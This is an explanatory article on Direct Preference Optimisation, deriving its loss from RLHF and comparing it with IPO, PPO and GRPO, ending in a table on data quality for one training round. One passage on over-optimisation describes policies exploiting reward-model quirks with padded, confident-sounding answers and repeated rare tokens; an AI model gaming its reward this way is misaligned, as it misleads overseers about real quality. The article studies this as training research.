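# Direct Preference Optimisation over one and many rounds: how it works and when the preference signal degrades

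## Language models, preference pairs and RLHF

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better response and away from the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler way to reach a goal that earlier work had pursued with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the scores they receive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates DPO's breakthrough to late 2023, when the makers of open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 got it to work well. Later open training recipes, including those for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, still use it.

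Many teams now run DPO in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new responses, which are ranked and paired for further training. This can improve the model for a while, then stall or make it worse, mostly because a comparison between two responses can convey only limited information. This section starts with the probabilities that DPO adjusts and with RLHF, the older method it came from.

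### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a response by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(*y* | *x*) for the probability it gives to response *y* for prompt *x*.

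A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to work with comfortably. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and the last term is all the tokens before it. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, which add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the response.

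A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token can only lower this sum, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others. If training makes one response less likely, others must become more likely, but not necessarily the one the trainers intended.

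After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict web text, a language model tends to continue a prompt even when the user wants an answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about internet gambling law and facts about the calendar.

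Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual fix. Trainers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to raise the total log-probability of those responses. The calculation leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). SFT works well for teaching the format of a helpful reply. But the model learns by imitation, from a dataset that contains no examples of what to avoid and nothing to show that one acceptable answer is better than another. A person or a stronger model also has to write all the good responses first.

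### Comparing answers instead of writing them

Judging which of two answers to a difficult question is better takes much less time and expertise than writing an ideal answer. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the reason researchers moved from demonstrations to comparisons. Lambert thinks that both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

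A comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The judge, meaning whatever makes the choice, may be a person, another language model, or a program that checks the answer to a maths problem against the key. "Chosen" means only that the judge rated one response above the other. Both responses may be wrong, or both right, and the model can still learn from a well-labelled pair.

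To train on such choices one needs an assumption about how they relate to quality. Most work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score *r*, the reward, and takes the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second to be

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

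where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the first response has a reward one point higher than the second, it has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of three points raises the chance to 95%. A lead of 0.2 gives 55%, and with no lead the choice is a coin toss.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged, so a preference label carries no information about whether the two responses were both excellent or both dreadful. The model also assumes a single underlying ranking, with disagreement between judges as noise around it. But people disagree because they want different things, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating their preferences as uniform often skews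 the trained model towards the majority. Despite this limitation, the simple version is good enough for most of what follows.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the three-stage pattern in 2022. The first stage is SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, according to Lambert.

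The second stage fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Trainers usually start from the SFT model and add a small output layer that produces the score. The SFT model writes pairs of responses, human labellers pick the better of each pair, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this. For each pair, training minimises

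$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

which is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the labeller actually made. If the reward model already puts the chosen response three points ahead, the loss is 0.05. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by one point, 1.31. The pairs it gets wrong therefore drive most of the learning. Once trained, as Xiao and Zhu note, the reward model scores responses one at a time. It no longer needs a pair, and it can grade text that no human has looked at.

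In the third stage the policy writes responses (to 31,000 prompts, in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score higher. Reward alone would be a poor target, so the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

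The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. In the second, π with the subscript "ref" is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model from which the policy started. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

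The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree. Because the average is over the policy's own responses, the divergence grows large when the policy favours text to which the reference model gives almost no probability. It grows much less when the policy stops producing text that the reference model would often write.

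The coefficient β sets the price of departure. Imagine a prompt with only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and a reference model that writes each half the time. A policy that writes A 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37. With β at 1, the gain of 0.40 barely covers the penalty, and the best available policy is more cautious: it writes A 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same move costs only 0.04, and the best policy writes A almost always. (The 73% is the Bradley–Terry figure for a difference of one point. That is no accident, and the derivation of DPO depends on it.)

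Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that moves away from the original model. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that moves too far ends up optimising for meaningless scores. Without the penalty, a policy may also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer and lose the variety of the original model.

The first of these dangers is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert's examples include padded, confident-sounding answers and repeated rare tokens that score well because of quirks in the reward model. He also reproduces a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a preference dataset in two, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further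 gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other, because the policy had begun to exploit the first model's peculiarities. A KL penalty reduces over-optimisation, but Lambert doubts that anything can eliminate it as long as the reward is a learned approximation of what people want.

The usual optimiser for the third stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the probability of tokens that lead to better scores than expected, and clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Xiao and Zhu count four models in the full procedure: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect. DPO keeps the same objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

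### AI judges and the benchmarks they mark

The preference labels used in RLHF no longer always come from humans. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading language model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was an early example of replacing human labels with the choices of a language model, which compared two responses using a written principle. AI judges have since become a default source of preference data, particularly for teams that cannot afford human labellers, although companies still value human data highly.

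Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. Bias is more worrying in repeated training because random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of pairs, whereas the policy will learn a consistent preference for a certain style. Several studies have found that language models favour their own responses over those of other models.

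AI judges also grade the finished models, and most experiments on repeated DPO report results on one or more of three benchmarks of this kind:

- AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, on a broad set of single instructions. Its main figure is the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts the share of wins statistically for response length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.
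- Arena-Hard also measures wins against a fixed baseline, but on harder prompts, selected from questions that real users put to models on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena.
- MT-Bench measures how well a model holds up over a short conversation. The judge gives marks out of ten for the answer to an opening question and for the answer to a follow-up.

All three benchmarks measure how highly a strong language model rates the answers, which is not the same as accuracy or skill at reasoning. Lambert places them in an early phase of the field, before harder tests of reasoning and tool use replaced them. If the judge that labelled the training pairs has the same preferences as the judge that marks the benchmark, a higher score may partly reflect those preferences.

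In the first round of DPO, the model's responses vary a good deal, and a judge can often tell which of two is better. Training makes the better kind more common, so in later rounds both responses in a pair may well be good. If the gap between their rewards shrinks from 1 point to 0.2, the judge's chance of picking the better one falls from 73% to 55% under the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of each label depends only on this gap, so the labels don't show that both responses have improved. DPO still trains the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, so the model learns whatever distinguishes them, which may have little to do with quality.

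## The DPO loss and its relation to RLHF

DPO trains on the same preference pairs as an RLHF reward model, and its loss has the same form. However, the policy itself provides the score that RLHF gets from a separate network. A response scores well if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues derived this score by solving the RLHF objective analytically and rearranging the solution.

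### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. Both parts are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The best policy has a closed form, meaning a formula that one can write down without running any optimisation:

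$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The partition function, Z(*x*), is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

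To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for *r* and put the result into the sum above. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar proof. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) connects the formula with theories of discrete choice, where it describes a decision-maker who is penalised for departing from a default.

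This explains the 73% in the earlier two-response example. The reference model produced A and B equally often, and their rewards were 1 and 0. With β at 1, the products are 0.5 × *e*¹ = 1.36 for A and 0.5 × *e*⁰ = 0.5 for B, so A's share of the total is 1.36/1.86 = 73%.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(*x*). Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows some 10⁵¹⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by sampling responses and scoring them. DPO gets round the sum by using the formula in reverse, to express the reward in terms of the policy:

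$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with β at 1, the first term is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. The second term is 0.62 for both, because it depends only on the prompt, and adding it restores the rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the second term drops out. Writing *s*(*y*) for the log-ratio in the first term, this leaves

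$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, s(y_1) - \beta\, s(y_2) \big)$$

This gives the probability of each label without a reward model and without the partition function. The remaining step is to put the policy in training, πθ, in place of the unknown π\*, and adjust its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} \right)$$

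The two terms in the brackets are the implicit rewards of the two responses, and their difference is the margin. The loss is the ordinary binary classification loss for predicting which response the judge chose.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as β times a log-ratio of probabilities does not limit the preferences or best policies it can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Every reward function differs in only this way from one that can be written as β times a log-ratio.

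### What one training step does

Training follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and takes small steps the opposite way. Writing *m* for the margin, the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) \right]$$

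The bracketed term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−*m*), which scales this update, is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. It is close to 1 when they strongly favour the rejected response and close to 0 when they strongly favour the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight and found that this could make the model's text degenerate.

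Here is a pair with β at 0.1. The log-probabilities are those of whole responses.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's log-probability | −40 | −38 |
| Policy's log-probability | −38 | −41 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | 2 | −3 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log-ratio) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474, and the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

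The policy usually starts training as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio and every margin is zero. The loss is then log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair, whether or not the policy already favours the chosen response. In the example, the reference model gave the rejected response about seven times the probability of the chosen one, but the initial weight would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped.

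The loss depends only on the margin, and different log-probabilities can produce the same margin. Suppose the policy's values were −42 and −45 instead of −38 and −41. The log-ratios would be −2 and −7, and the margin would still be 0.5, even though both responses would be less likely than under the reference model. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the chosen response's probability.

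The loss contains no explicit KL penalty, but β controls how far the policy moves. A larger β lets the policy fit the labels with a smaller change in its probabilities. With β at 0.5, for example, the log-probabilities in the table give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of only 0.076. Disagreement among judges also limits how far the policy moves. If 73% of judges prefer one response and 27% the other, the opposing updates balance at a margin of 1, or a difference of 10 between the log-ratios when β is 0.1. At 99% agreement, they balance at a margin of 4.6, or a difference of 46.

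Plain DPO never samples from the model it trains. Each training step uses two existing responses, and trainers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance. In the original recipe, the reference model generates both responses, but many teams use public datasets generated by other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, so that it resembles the source of the data. Even then, the responses stay fixed as the policy changes during training.

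### Near-certain preferences and IPO

If every judge prefers the same response, no finite margin minimises the loss. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the optimum in this case gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy near the reference model.

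True unanimity may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three judges chosen at random will all pick it about half the time. If each pair gets only one label, every pair looks unanimous, and a response that loses its only comparison has an optimal probability of zero because of that one label.

An RLHF reward model has the same problem in principle, since fitting unanimous labels exactly requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice trainers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and its scores stay finite. The KL penalty can then counterbalance the reward. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this accidental protection.

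Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the classification loss with a squared error. Writing *h* for the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, it minimises, up to a constant factor,

$$\left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for *h* is 5. In the worked example *h* is 2 − (−3) = 5, so IPO would leave the gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.378. If *h* exceeded 5, IPO would reduce it. When labels for a pair conflict, their opposing targets average to a smaller gap, so the pair moves the policy less.

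Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair, in which one response beat the other two. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved towards always producing the winner at every value of β they tried. Under IPO, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model. The experiments used only a handful of responses and no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but are a weaker guide to the size of the effect in practice. Trainers can also limit this drift in DPO by stopping early, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge.

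### What the equivalence with RLHF requires

Assuming that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, π\*. It does not guarantee that actual training runs of the two methods will reach the same policy, which also requires a network that can represent π\* and plentiful data that covers the responses that matter.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, provided that RLHF fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and the loss has a finite minimum. But when the assumption fails, that optimum no longer reliably reflects what people want. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so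 both DPO and RLHF would leave the policy unchanged.

#### Policies and reward models of limited capacity

A network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent the ideal policy or the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares how these limits affect RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the ideal policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO finds the policy whose log-ratios best predict the labels, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. Online DPO, which samples new responses during training, cannot always close this gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage, because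 RLHF optimises the wrong reward. If both networks are too limited, either method can do better.

Small experiments were consistent with this analysis. Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when they instead froze most of the reward model's layers.

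Limited data creates a further gap, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy's probabilities at each token have to reflect how well the response is likely to turn out. That depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only *k* out of *d* features of a response affect its reward. With *n* pairs, the error of a suitable reward learner shrinks like (*k* log *d*)/*n*, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than *d*/*n*. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as much data as the reward learner.

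That proof covers only two-token responses, and its reward learner searches for the few features that matter, which takes a lot of computation at scale. For a learner that needs less computation, the error bound is too loose to show any advantage over DPO at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. The experiments still support the general idea. With between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

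#### A reference model that favours the wrong response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only if the reference model is not too strongly in favour of the rejected response. Their starting point is a consequence of the closed form:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})}{\beta}$$

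Suppose the chosen response's reward is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, and β is 0.1. Compared with the reference model, the best policy then raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected response's. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 8 higher, the best policy's is still 3 higher, so it writes the rejected response about 20 times as often as the chosen one. The loss can fall steadily as training moves the policy towards this result.

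This warning is useful, but it probably does not separate DPO from RLHF. The equation describes the best policy for RLHF, and that policy would also keep favouring the rejected response. Yang and colleagues accept this, and for RLHF they describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The problem seems to lie in the objective that both methods share, because the penalty outweighs the preference when the reference model is poor enough and β is large enough. Their proposed fix, Constrained Preference Optimisation, changes that objective by adding a constraint that favours policies that rank the chosen response higher.

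#### Responses that the data does not cover

The KL penalty in RLHF penalises the policy when it starts to generate responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The DPO loss contains terms only for the responses in the dataset, so it does not stop the probability removed from a rejected response from moving to text that no judge has seen.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The reference model writes each of two responses half the time and never writes a third. The only pair in the dataset prefers the first response to the second. The DPO loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the second response approaches zero, even if the policy then writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. RLHF cannot reach that policy, because the penalty for writing something that the reference model never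 writes is infinite. IPO does not prevent this either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar case in which infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss, because the data fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses it covers.

The loss allows such a policy, but training does not necessarily produce one. Xu and colleagues tested this by training small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses to each. For one response that the preference data did not cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23.

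They found a larger effect in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, then trained it on a safety dataset whose responses came from other sources. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and DPO on the model's own newly sampled responses raised it further. The mismatch between the data and the policy evidently caused much of DPO's shortfall.

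### DPO and reinforcement learning in experiments

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Over 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. In the second, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In the third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO roughly matched sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The team used this method as a stand-in for PPO because they had no working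 PPO model for that task.

PPO's performance depends heavily on its implementation. Xu and colleagues tested it with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a programming benchmark. A standard version of PPO lowered the share of introductory problems the model solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled rewards and a slowly updated reference model raised the share to 44.4%. With these changes, PPO also did better than DPO on dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

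The gap was widest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code. In DPO the model learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, whereas in PPO it learned from programs it wrote itself, so this result may be due as much to the source of the programs as to the loss.

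A broader comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on each of five preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. Compared with DPO, it scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best.

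#### The same loss with fresh responses

PPO differs from DPO in its optimisation method and in training on new responses from the current policy. To separate these differences, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the DPO loss throughout, training Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task. They trained one group of models on the original preference pairs. For the other group, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and used the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest as the new pair. They kept everything else the same, including the number of training steps.

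GPT-4o judged the summaries from models that had trained on their own responses to be clearly better. An offline DPO model also improved when it was then trained this way, with no additional human labels. This is puzzling because the new labels came from a reward model trained only on the original human labels, and sampling from the policy cannot create new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions, with a reward model and a policy of matching capacity, the two methods give the same result.

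They considered six explanations. Better regularisation could not fully explain the advantage, since both groups used the same regulariser. If the extra samples had made optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further, but almost tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. The advantage also remained when all the original pairs came from a single model, so it did not depend on the reward model having learned from unusually varied data.

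The explanation that held up best was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for telling good summaries from bad, and training the policy against that rule restricts the search to policies that score well under it. Two results suggest this. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size. Swamy and colleagues also found that the policy's own log-probabilities, used as a reward, predicted held-out preferences less accurately than a separate reward model, and that DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate of all. This fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that a policy is harder to learn than a reward. However, the evidence all comes from one task, and Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one with the least evidence against it.

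#### Online DPO against GRPO

By 2025, many teams had replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, so it needs no value model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared GRPO with DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied how often the model that wrote the responses received the latest parameters: never (offline), every few steps (semi-online) or at every step (online).

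They trained one set of models on maths problems, with a program to check the answers, and another on real user requests, with a reward model as judge. For the maths models, the table gives accuracy on the Math500 problems. For the models trained on user requests, it gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by a version of GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard score, judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
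|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

With fresh responses, DPO performed about as well as GRPO. The difference on Math500 was well within the margin of error, and each method led on one of the two chat benchmarks. Offline DPO was behind on all three. The results suggest that most of the weakness that earlier studies attributed to the DPO loss came from training on old responses. However, the experiments used only one starting model. The AlpacaEval figures also need some caution, because the reward model favoured long answers and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when they chose which version of each model to test. Online DPO on user requests alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4%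 to 35.0%, a drop that did not show up on the chat benchmarks.

Online DPO still takes less memory than GRPO because each training step needs only two responses per prompt rather than a whole group. If the model generating responses receives new parameters only every few steps, it can also generate many responses in parallel while training continues. But Lanchantin and colleagues reported that DPO was often unstable, with runs that suddenly diverged until the researchers changed the optimiser's settings.

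### DPO in current training recipes

DPO is still a standard method. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, who include DPO co-inventor Stefano Ermon, presented it as one alongside supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. But its role is often narrower than in 2023. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that the makers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used online reinforcement learning. For reasoning, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has become the usual choice.

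Open recipes often combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly have checkable answers. SmolLM 3, a small model from Hugging Face, uses a variant of DPO after supervised fine-tuning but has no reinforcement learning stage. In recipes like these, DPO uses comparisons to improve a model's general behaviour with relatively little compute, including on requests whose answers no program can check.

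## Running one round of DPO

A round of DPO starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts. The trainers collect responses, have a judge score them, form preference pairs and train the model on those pairs. For a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the training itself takes between a few hours and half a day. The loss needs only a few lines of code, so most of the decisions concern the data. Most problems arise because the loss can fall while the model gets worse.

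### Prompts, responses and labels

The prompts should resemble the requests the model will face and should not have appeared in its SFT data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) drew its prompts from two public collections, keeping 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback after filtering.

Each prompt then needs at least two responses, either from a public dataset or sampled from the model. When Pan and colleagues sampled new ones, they drew eight responses per prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long, at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. If it is too low, the eight responses will be nearly the same, and if it is too high, many will contain careless errors.

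A judge scores the responses, and the trainers pair a high-scoring one with a lower-scoring one. Pan and colleagues used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as the judge. They compared it with a language model judge on 10,000 prompts where the two disagreed about which response was better. Training on the reward model's choices gave the better result.

### How good the two responses need to be

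Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely decides how good the trained model can be, and that the rejected ones matter much less. They begin with the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π with the subscript "c" and the rejected ones, independently, from a distribution with the subscript "r", that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{c}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{r}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

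Training therefore favours responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. When β is 1 and the rejected responses are sampled from the reference model, two of the terms cancel and the policy matches the distribution of chosen responses, so it can be no better than they are.

This limit is fairly loose at the usual values of β. Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses are correct, compared with 50% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's responses. With β at 1, the best policy is correct 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies to the tenth power, and the best policy is correct 98% of the time. But no value of β helps with a kind of response that never appears among the chosen ones.

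By the same formula, replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones changes the policy little, because the chosen set contains hardly anything like either. But if the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy stays at the reference model.

To test this, Pan and colleagues used five responses per prompt, which the reward model ranked from worst to best. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different pairings of these responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

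| Quality of the response that varied | Rejected response varied, chosen always best | Chosen response varied, rejected always worst |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5 | – |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Best | – | 36.5 |

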